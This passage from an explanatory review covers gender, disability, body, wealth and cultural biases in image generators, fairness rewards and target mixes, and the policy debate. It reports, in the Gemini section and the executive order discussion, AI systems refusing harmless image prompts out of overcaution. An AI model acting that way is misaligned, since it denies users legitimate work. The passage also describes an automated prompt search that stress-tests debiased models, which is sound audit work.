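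All four generators showed women performing a task or looking down at their work less often than men, and posing or standing idle more often. Men were more likely to be shown with a hose, mop or gavel. PixArt-Σ drew the man doing the work in 18 of the 20 occupations. The gap was usually wider in occupations with few women. Women also looked 1.8 to 9.1 years younger than men on average, depending on the generator.

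Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the job causes the difference in posture, since it disappears from plain portraits of "a man" or "a woman". This is convincing for head tilt, but the difference in working versus posing would disappear regardless, because a plain portrait involves no work. The size of that difference is also uncertain. In images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, women performed a task 6 percentage points less often than men according to one vision-language model's labels, and 19 points less often according to another's. No human raters checked the labels.

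### The first steps fix the pose

At the start of sampling, noise hides all fine detail, so the model can only set the broad layout, such as where the body is and whether it leans over a machine. Later steps build on that layout. Chakraborty and colleagues decoded the model's prediction of the final image after every step. On three generators, the difference in layout between the man's and the woman's images reached 80% of its final size within about the first 12% of the steps, while on PixArt-Σ it took 25%.

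When an image is started with the prompt for a man, to get the working pose, and then switched to the prompt for a woman, it often keeps the first gender. The images kept 57–81% of the first prompt's layout, but on FLUX.1-dev only half showed the gender in the second prompt.

The team's sampler, Early Attribute Marginalization (EAM), averages the predictions for both genders during the first $K$ steps and then follows the user's prompt alone:

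$$v_i = \begin{cases} \tfrac12\,v(x_i,\text{man}) + \tfrac12\,v(x_i,\text{woman}) & i \le K \\ v(x_i,\text{requested gender}) & i > K \end{cases}$$

Averaging steers the image towards layouts that are plausible under both prompts and not specific to either gender. $K$ ranges from 6 of 28 steps on FLUX.1-dev to 20 of 50 on Stable Diffusion 2.0. EAM needs no training and takes about 1.2 times the usual computation.

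In the table, the structural gap combines differences in pose, gaze, activity, framing and objects into one number, measured in standard deviations. The next column adds up the separate gaps that the occupation causes, ignoring their direction.

| Generator | Structural gap before | Structural gap after | Job-related gaps left | Images with the requested gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 38% | 95.2% |
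| SD 3.5 Medium | 0.61 | 0.02 | 28% | 99.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.56 | 0.12 | 42% | 98.6% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 0.14 | 40% | 100% |

EAM reduces the structural gap by 79–97%, but opposite differences can cancel out in this measure. Fair Diffusion, which steers the sampler away from chosen concepts, had the lowest structural gap of any practical method on Stable Diffusion 2.0, at 0.02. But it had reversed some of the roles (in one pair, the woman mopped while the man stood by), and the job-related gaps grew to 129% of their original size. By this stricter measure, EAM removes 58–72% of the gaps. Some of the remainder is noise, and on Stable Diffusion 2.0 all of it could be.

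EAM narrows the gender gap in who performs a task partly by showing men doing so less often. Women performed the task 3.4 to 10.2 points more often, and men 2.2 to 5.8 points less often. The gap in expression and attire fell by only 13–28%, because smiles and clothes take shape later in sampling. EAM also changed the perceived skin tone in about half of the pairs, which could disturb a racial balance achieved by a fairness reward.

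### The white coat at the beach

*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image generators drop details that no longer fit when the setting changes, such as a doctor's white coat on a beach. The study prompted four generators for 92 occupations with no setting, a typical setting or an unrelated one, and used a vision-language model to label 30 attributes in 66,240 images.

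Many details persisted. Doctors wore a coat in 31–50% of images, depending on the generator, and the rate differed by at most about 12 points between settings. Dancers were women in 98–100% of images and slim in 95–99%. These examples aren't typical of all 92 occupations, because Kolli and colleagues chose them to illustrate persistence. Some persistent details are harmless, such as a welder's gloves, which are part of the job.

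Kolli and colleagues report in their abstract that attributes become more concentrated in unrelated settings. Their measure of concentration, one minus the normalised entropy, rises from 0.452 to 0.499 when all occupations are pooled, but within single occupations it falls on average, from 0.724 to 0.694. Unrelated settings therefore seem to make occupations look more alike without making each one more stereotyped. They also report that 93% of the links between occupations and attributes are stable under rewording. But the average attribute label in that test appeared in only 1.2% of images, so most of the comparisons had little chance of detecting a change.

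### Searching for prompts that bring back the skew

Plitsis and colleagues found much larger effects of wording, because they searched for them. In their method, a language model writes a neutral-looking prompt $s$ word by word, while small classifiers read the generator's internal activations and estimate how likely the picture is to show, say, a man. The search keeps the candidates with the highest value of

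$$\log P(s) + \lambda \log \bar P(\text{man} \mid s)$$

where $P(s)$ is the language model's probability for the text, $\bar P$ is the classifiers' average over several images, and $\lambda$ sets how hard the search pushes towards men. The first term keeps the prompt readable. The team tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on two corrected versions of it, Shen and colleagues' fine-tuned model and DiffLens, which intervenes during sampling. The table shows the share of men.

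| Prompts | Original model | Shen and colleagues | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written occupation prompts | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Language model alone | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model told to favour men | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Automated search ($\lambda = 100$) | 91% | 76% | 67% |

Shen and colleagues' model looks balanced on the prompts it was built for, but the search found ordinary sentences that make it generate three men for every woman. The search was much less successful at skewing the images toward women, reaching only 42% women.

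Adding "focusing intently" to "artist" raised the share of men in the original model's images from 58% to 79%, while adding "ethereally beautiful" produced 84% women. The original mix of artists left room for these shifts, whereas Kolli's dancers were almost all women before the setting changed. The team discarded 22% of the male-biased prompts that the search found for Shen and colleagues' model because they indicated gender, but a published example for doctors still contains "her patient's well-being".

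### Disability

Disabled people rarely appear in images made from neutral prompts. According to University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes*, a University of Toronto team generated 120 full-body portraits of "a male" or "a female" on three platforms, and none showed a physically disabled person, a woman over 40 or a bald man.

When a prompt mentions disability, image generators usually show a person in a wheelchair. For *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) generated 119,680 images with 17 models and sorted them into ten clusters by appearance. Two of the clusters consist mainly of people in wheelchairs, and their figures imply that these two contain about 73% of the images for "disabled" prompts. Older white women appeared 11 times as often for these prompts as for the same prompts with no mention of disability.

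The wheelchair clusters also had the highest CLIP scores for matching the prompt, 0.22 and 0.24, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the others. A reward for following the prompt might therefore strengthen the stereotype. But the clusters contain images for different disabilities, so the wheelchairs may not explain the higher scores. A better test would compare pictures with and without a wheelchair for the same prompt.

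No classifier can count people with cognitive disabilities in a picture. Lichtenberg and colleagues left these disabilities out because they are hard to see, yet they affect 13.8% of US adults, more than the 12.2% with mobility impairments.

### Body type and wealth

For *Decoding Fatphobia*, Warren, Weiss and colleagues (2025) generated 4,000 DALL-E 3 images of people with good or bad qualities, such as "diligent" or "lazy", and four raters judged each person's weight. Only 3.4% of the people were overweight or obese, compared with 73% of US adults, and none of these were among the 2,023 people generated from positive words.

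*Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* (Wiegand, Jung and colleagues, 2025) found a similar shortage in four commercial generators. Of the patients in 9,060 images, 3–5% were overweight, compared with 32% of the general population. Obesity was one of the 29 diseases in the prompts, so about 3.4% of the images were meant to show it, and these alone could account for most of the overweight patients. Many images showed only part of the body, which makes weight hard to judge.

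Generated faces are also unusually attractive. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) audited 27 generators, and automated measures rated 23% of the faces as more attractive than the median professional fashion model.

The wealth described in a prompt also affects the body types that image generators draw. Warren's raters judged 87% of the people drawn for "poor" to be underweight, compared with 20% for "wealthy". *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI* reports that Stable Diffusion associated wealth and citizenship with white skin, and criminality with darker skin. A set of images could have equal shares of every racial group even if all the rich people in it were white.

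### The default country

Generated pictures inherit the geographic skew of web captions, even when they show no people. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) prompted five generators for houses, staple foods, clothing and 33 other subjects in six countries, then repeated the prompts without naming a country. The images from the prompts without a country most resembled the American ones, with a similarity of 0.892, about the same as the similarity between the images of China and Korea (0.888). The US was the only Western country in the test, so the default could be generically Western rather than American.

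Naming a country in a prompt can produce clichés. *Culture in Action* (2025) lists details that generators exaggerate, such as cuckoo clocks and half-timbered houses in images of Germans eating, or pickup trucks in images of Americans eating. Some clichés come from the language model that many services use to expand the user's prompt. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that this step adds stock words, such as "flamenco" and "paella" for Spain or "chalet" and "fondue" for Switzerland. Retraining the image generator wouldn't stop the language model from adding them.

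The usual scores can miss cultural errors. In *Exposing Blindspots*, image-editing models changed a picture five times in a row to represent a given country. The CLIP score stayed flat or rose slightly, while ratings from people who knew the country fell sharply. A second metric turns facts from Wikipedia into yes-or-no questions and has a vision-language model answer them about the image. Scores on this metric fell along with the human ratings.

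### Several people in one picture

Group scenes can look fairer than portraits. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026), GPT Image 2 drew no significant surplus of men in pictures of software teams, and Imagen 4 drew a much smaller surplus in teams than in pictures of one person. Most teams also had a mix of skin tones.

Counting men and women misses differences in how much power their roles have. Chakraborty and colleagues cite work by Yixin Wan and Kai-Wei Chang, who found that generators tend to give the man the more powerful role in pictures of a man and a woman. A picture of a male CEO and his female assistant, for example, would count as balanced because it shows one man and one woman.

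### Could these become rewards?

A vision-language model's answers could serve as the reward for most of these biases.

| Bias | What could score it | One image or a set? |
|---|---|---|
| Posing instead of working | "Is this person doing the job?" | one, or matched sets of men and women |
| Work clothes in the wrong setting | "Does the clothing suit the place?" | one |
| Skews that wording brings back | the usual attribute classifier, on prompts from the search | a set |
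| Disability | a detector for wheelchairs, canes and other aids | a set |
| Body type | a rating on a weight scale | a set |
| Wealth | a rating of clothes and surroundings, combined with race labels | a set |
| Default country | a guess at the country | a set |
| Errors about a named country | questions based on an encyclopedia | one |
| Power between two people | "Who has the senior role?" | a set |

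None of these studies trained a generator on such a reward. Plitsis and colleagues suggest adding their prompts to the training data of debiasing methods but didn't try it. Wan and Chang do have a method, Fair-Critic, for correcting power roles. The March 2026 GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues lists directions such as text rendering, photorealism and identity preservation, but none for culture, disability or depiction. It could have missed work published since then.

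Posing is probably the easiest bias to start with. If the prompt says "working as a firefighter", a picture of someone working is right and one of someone posing is arguably wrong, like a picture of whiskey for the prompt "Four roses". A fixed bonus for showing people at work then can't overshoot, because the goal is for everyone to be working. A generator could still get the bonus without showing real work, for instance by putting a hose in the hands of someone smiling at the camera.

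A reward that only closes the gap between men and women is riskier. Suppose 25% of the women and 75% of the men are shown working, and the reward is minus the squared difference between these shares. Training then pushes the women's share up and the men's share down equally hard, so half of each group could end up shown idle. Either reward would have to change the early denoising steps, where the pose forms.

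Body type is harder to correct, because the model may draw almost no fat people to reward. None of the 2,023 people drawn for Warren's positive words were fat, so the true rate is probably below 0.15%. If an open model had the same skew, at most about one in 40 batches of 16 images would contain an example to reward. MultiMaxPO, which credits the best example of each group, could instead start from the heaviest person in each batch.

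## What mix of people should the reward aim for?

A developer has to choose a target mix before training with a fairness reward, and the choice depends on values as well as measurements. Nearly all the experiments described so far aimed for equal shares. Shen and colleagues note that views of fairness differ between contexts and that absolute equality might not always be best. The main alternatives are to match the real makeup of the occupation, match the local or world population, or let the user set the mix.

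### The case for each target

Giving each group an equal share of images requires no population statistics and treats no group as the normal one. In *Fair Diffusion: Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) argue that showing both men and women in occupations dominated by one gender can encourage young people to follow their own interests. But equal shares depend on which groups are listed, and they give a tiny group as many images as a huge one.

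Matching each group's real share of an occupation makes the images more accurate. Someone who generates 100 images of nurses for a report on hospital staffing gets a set that resembles the actual staff. The developer can also cite published figures instead of defending a personal view. However, these figures differ between countries, and none exist for "a trustworthy person" or "someone walking a dog". They also reflect any past discrimination in hiring.

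A population target avoids that last problem because it reflects who could hold a job rather than who holds it now. Unlike equal shares, it gives larger groups more images. But the right population is hard to choose. About six in ten people live in Asia, so a world target would make most people in the default images Asian, which would look odd to a user who wants pictures of a town council in Peru.

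One option is to let users set the mix, since they know what the pictures are for. *DebiasPI* (Bonna, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does this for news editors who use DALL-E 3 and can't retrain it. The editor enters how many images of each group to make. After each image, the tool lowers that group's count by one, and when a count reaches zero, it prompts the generator to stop drawing that group. Early images therefore still follow the generator's skew, and an editor who stops halfway gets an unbalanced set. Splitting the job into smaller batches reduces this problem. Controlling one attribute can also affect others. When the team asked for a balance of races, the gender balance improved but skin tones became less varied.

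Friedrich and colleagues also mention the option of temporarily over-representing a group, for instance in advertisements that draw attention to discrimination. They don't endorse any particular proportion, and they warn that a tool for setting the mix can just as easily make a bias worse.

### A nurse under four targets

Suppose women make up 90% of the nurses in a country and half of its population. Three models draw women in 99%, 90% and 50% of their images for "a portrait of a nurse". The table shows the percentage of each model's images in which the nurse's gender would have to change to meet each target.

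| Target share of women | Model with 99% women | Model with 90% women | Model with 50% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (50%) | 49% | 40% | 0% |
| The country's nurses (90%) | 9% | 0% | 40% |
| The country's population (50%) | 49% | 40% | 0% |
| One user's choice (70%) | 29% | 20% | 20% |

The second model is perfectly fair if the target is the country's nurses, but its Fairness Score is only 0.2 if the target is equal shares. The third model is perfectly fair under equal shares but not when the target is the country's nurses, so a reward that turned the second model into the third would remove a bias or create one, depending on the target. The first model misses all four targets in the same direction, so moving it from 99% to 90% improves it under all of them.

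Equal shares match population shares for gender, but the two can differ widely for race. If five groups make up 60%, 20%, 12%, 5% and 3% of a country, a model that matches its population exactly has a Fairness Score of 0.5. The original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored almost the same, 0.494, when measured with FairFace, so the score alone can't distinguish a model that matches a country's population from one that reproduces the mix of people in web data.

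### Writing an unequal target into a reward

Chen and colleagues describe how to adapt Fair-GRPO, their counting reward, to any target. If $t_k$ is the target share of group $k$, and $N_k$ of the $N$ images in a batch show that group, each of those images gets

$$r_k = \log\frac{N\,t_k + \epsilon}{N_k + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The reward is zero when the group has exactly its target number of images, positive when it has too few and negative when it has too many. In a batch of 20 nurses with 15 women and 5 men, the same images get opposite rewards under two targets:

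| Target share of women | Reward for each woman's image | Reward for each man's image |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.41 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.18 | −0.92 |

Chen and colleagues say that setting equal targets recovers their original reward. The two formulas give zero reward in the same cases but differ in the size of other rewards. For example, the original gives each woman's image in this batch −1.10. All their experiments aimed for equal shares, so they have not tested unequal targets.

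Training would probably miss the target somewhat. With batches of 20, a target of 10% men and no KL penalty, it would settle at about 7% men, where the average rewards for men and women are equal. The share falls short because an image of a man is more likely to come from a batch that happens to contain several men, where it gets a low reward. If the target is below about 5%, even one man is too many for a batch of 20, and training would remove men altogether. Larger batches reduce the error.

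In MultiMaxPO, Onoda and colleagues multiply each group's best score in a set by a weight $w_d$, which they set to 1 for every group in their experiments on people. Raising a group's weight raises its share, but the weights are not themselves target shares. With two groups, a classifier that is always certain, and no KL penalty, the best mix for sets of $k$ images satisfies

$$\frac{q_{\text{women}}}{q_{\text{men}}} = \left(\frac{w_{\text{women}}}{w_{\text{men}}}\right)^{1/(k-1)}$$

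where $q$ is a group's share of the model's images. If women have nine times the weight of men, the result depends heavily on the set size:

| Images per set | Share of women at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 16 | 54% |

The effect fades because a large set almost always contains both groups. The best score for women is then already about as high as it can get, so giving it more weight does little to make the model generate more women.

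Onoda and colleagues tested this on their toy model with nine clusters of points, giving one rare cluster a weight of 8 and the others a weight of 1. By their formula, the rare cluster's share should be 66% with sets of three and 16% with sets of 32, compared with 11% under equal shares. The trained model followed the same trend. For images, a developer would have to work out the weights for the chosen set size. With sets of five, making one of five racial groups 60% of the images and splitting the rest equally takes a weight about 26 times that of each other group. MultiMaxPO also rescales each group's credits during training, which could shift the final mix.

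Shen and colleagues' loss handles unequal targets more simply. It draws labels at random from the target mix and assigns faces to them, so a target of 75% young and 25% old people (roughly 40 and over) means drawing three "young" labels for every "old" one. The team applied the age target separately within each combination of gender and race, because otherwise the model could have met it by generating young white women and old Black men.

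This is the only one of the three methods whose developers tested an unequal target on pictures of people. The average share of older people came very close to the target, and the standard deviation of that share across occupations fell from 26 to 9 points. But the target was three-quarters young for every occupation. The original model drew only old senators, which is close to the truth, and the target pushed it towards making most of them young. A realistic age target would need a separate number for each occupation.

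### Prompts whose context fixes the answer

No single mix suits every prompt. Onoda and colleagues say that equal shares suit prompts that leave appearance open, such as occupations, but not prompts whose context implies a particular group. A portrait of George Washington should look like him, and a scene of Vikings in a longship allows only a narrow range of people. "A medieval blacksmith" is less clear, since most but not all were men. Context can also fix one attribute and leave another open. For example, a class at a village school in Nigeria in 1960 should show Black children, but they can be boys, girls or both.

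The formulas above can accommodate this, because a developer can choose different targets or weights for each prompt. Deciding which prompts need them is harder. A developer could have a language model sort the training prompts into open and fixed ones, then apply the fairness reward only to the open ones and reward accuracy on the rest. Leaving the fixed prompts out of training is riskier, because the image generator then gets no signal to treat a prompt for a Viking differently from one for a dentist. Published tests of fairness rewards have not covered historical scenes or overcorrection on explicit prompts.

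### The Gemini episode

In February 2024, Google released an image feature in its Gemini app that made this mistake. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) describes outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to draw white people. Google paused the generation of people about three weeks after the launch and published an explanation the next day, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

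Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. The feature failed, according to Raghavan, because the tuning didn't account for prompts that clearly should not show a range, and because the model became far more cautious than intended over time and refused some harmless prompts. A request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should have produced what the user asked for.

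The episode shows what happens when a developer applies a target meant for open prompts to all prompts, and a reward could cause the same failure. It doesn't prove that debiasing fails, as is sometimes claimed, because it concerned the tuning of one deployed product. Raghavan doesn't mention a fairness reward in the post or say whether Google rewrote prompts, fine-tuned the model or did something else, so the episode isn't evidence about Fair-GRPO, MultiMaxPO or any other published reward.

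### The US order and later rules

President Trump signed the White House's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. The order cites an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people. It counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the harms of diversity, equity and inclusion policies. At the signing, Trump promised that the government would use only AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality", as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

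Two of the order's three examples concern pictures, but its binding rules cover only large language models, which it defines as models that produce natural-language responses. Federal agencies may buy only those that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build ideological judgements into the outputs unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. The order doesn't regulate private use, but it could still influence what developers sell to everyone because the government is the technology industry's biggest customer, as Axios pointed out in *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

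The order left other kinds of AI to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issued its guidance in December 2025. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that agencies should also apply the guidance to image and voice tools. CDO Magazine quotes weaker wording, under which agencies should consider certain factors when deciding whether to apply the requirements to models other than language models. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) exempts language models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source licence, though agencies should still check those models first. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, according to Government Executive (2025).

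The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for the whole government, then drafted a standard clause. The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for AI in general. A revision in June 2026 made the "Unbiased AI" provisions stricter, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. But the revision also focused on language models, and the clause's title now mentions only them. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August 2026, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a group of government suppliers, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). An image service that uses a language model to rewrite prompts might still fall under such a clause.

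None of these texts specifies which mix of nurses is neutral. A developer who sells to the government would probably be safest with a target that users can see and change, because the order makes an exception for judgements that are readily accessible to users. A hidden target of equal shares would be harder to defend.

### Should developers change the default?

Supporters of balanced defaults argue that an untouched model is not neutral. Friedrich and colleagues note that LAION-5B contains many stock photos and represents neither reality nor the whole internet. Samplers can exaggerate the dataset's skews, and generators show women less often than US workforce figures would suggest, even in many jobs that women mostly do. On this view, balancing the images corrects an error that the developer introduced by choosing the data and the sampler. Most users type a short prompt and accept the result,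 so the default largely determines who appears in advertisements, slides and schoolbooks. If those images shape what people expect a judge or an engineer to look like, a developer who leaves the skew in place is spreading it. Shen and colleagues warn that this could restrict opportunities for minority groups.

Opponents can accept that web data are skewed and still object to the remedy. They can argue that a person who types "a nurse" hasn't asked for the developer's opinion about who should become one. If the developer silently changes the mix, users can't tell whether a set of images reflects the world or a company policy, and a pupil who sees equal numbers of male and female nurses learns something false. Choosing what to balance is also political. The rewards described here balance gender, race and age but not religion or social class, and a few companies would make that choice for everyone.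 At least no one introduced the inherited errors to promote a view, and users who want a different mix can ask for it.

Part of this disagreement is over a factual question, how much default images change people's expectations. Neither Friedrich's nor Shen's team measured this, though both cite research on the influence of images. A small effect would weaken the case for going beyond accuracy, while a large one would weaken the claim that leaving the default alone is harmless.

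The two sides also disagree less often than the nurse example suggests. Women are nearly half of US scientists, for example, but all four models in Gupta and Brown's study drew far fewer. Raising women's share to the real one would make the pictures more accurate and almost balanced, so either side would have little reason to object. The two targets differ widely in occupations such as nursing, where equal shares would make an accurate model less accurate. Overriding the real shares unasked is hardest to justify in those occupations, so the case for letting users choose is strongest there.

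Letting users choose the mix is awkward with a fairness reward because training fixes one target in the weights. A developer could train a separate LoRA adapter for each of several targets, publish what each aims for, and let the user pick one or none. Friedrich and colleagues avoid the extra training in Fair Diffusion, where going from a 50/50 mix to 70/30 only requires changing the probability that the sampler picks each group.
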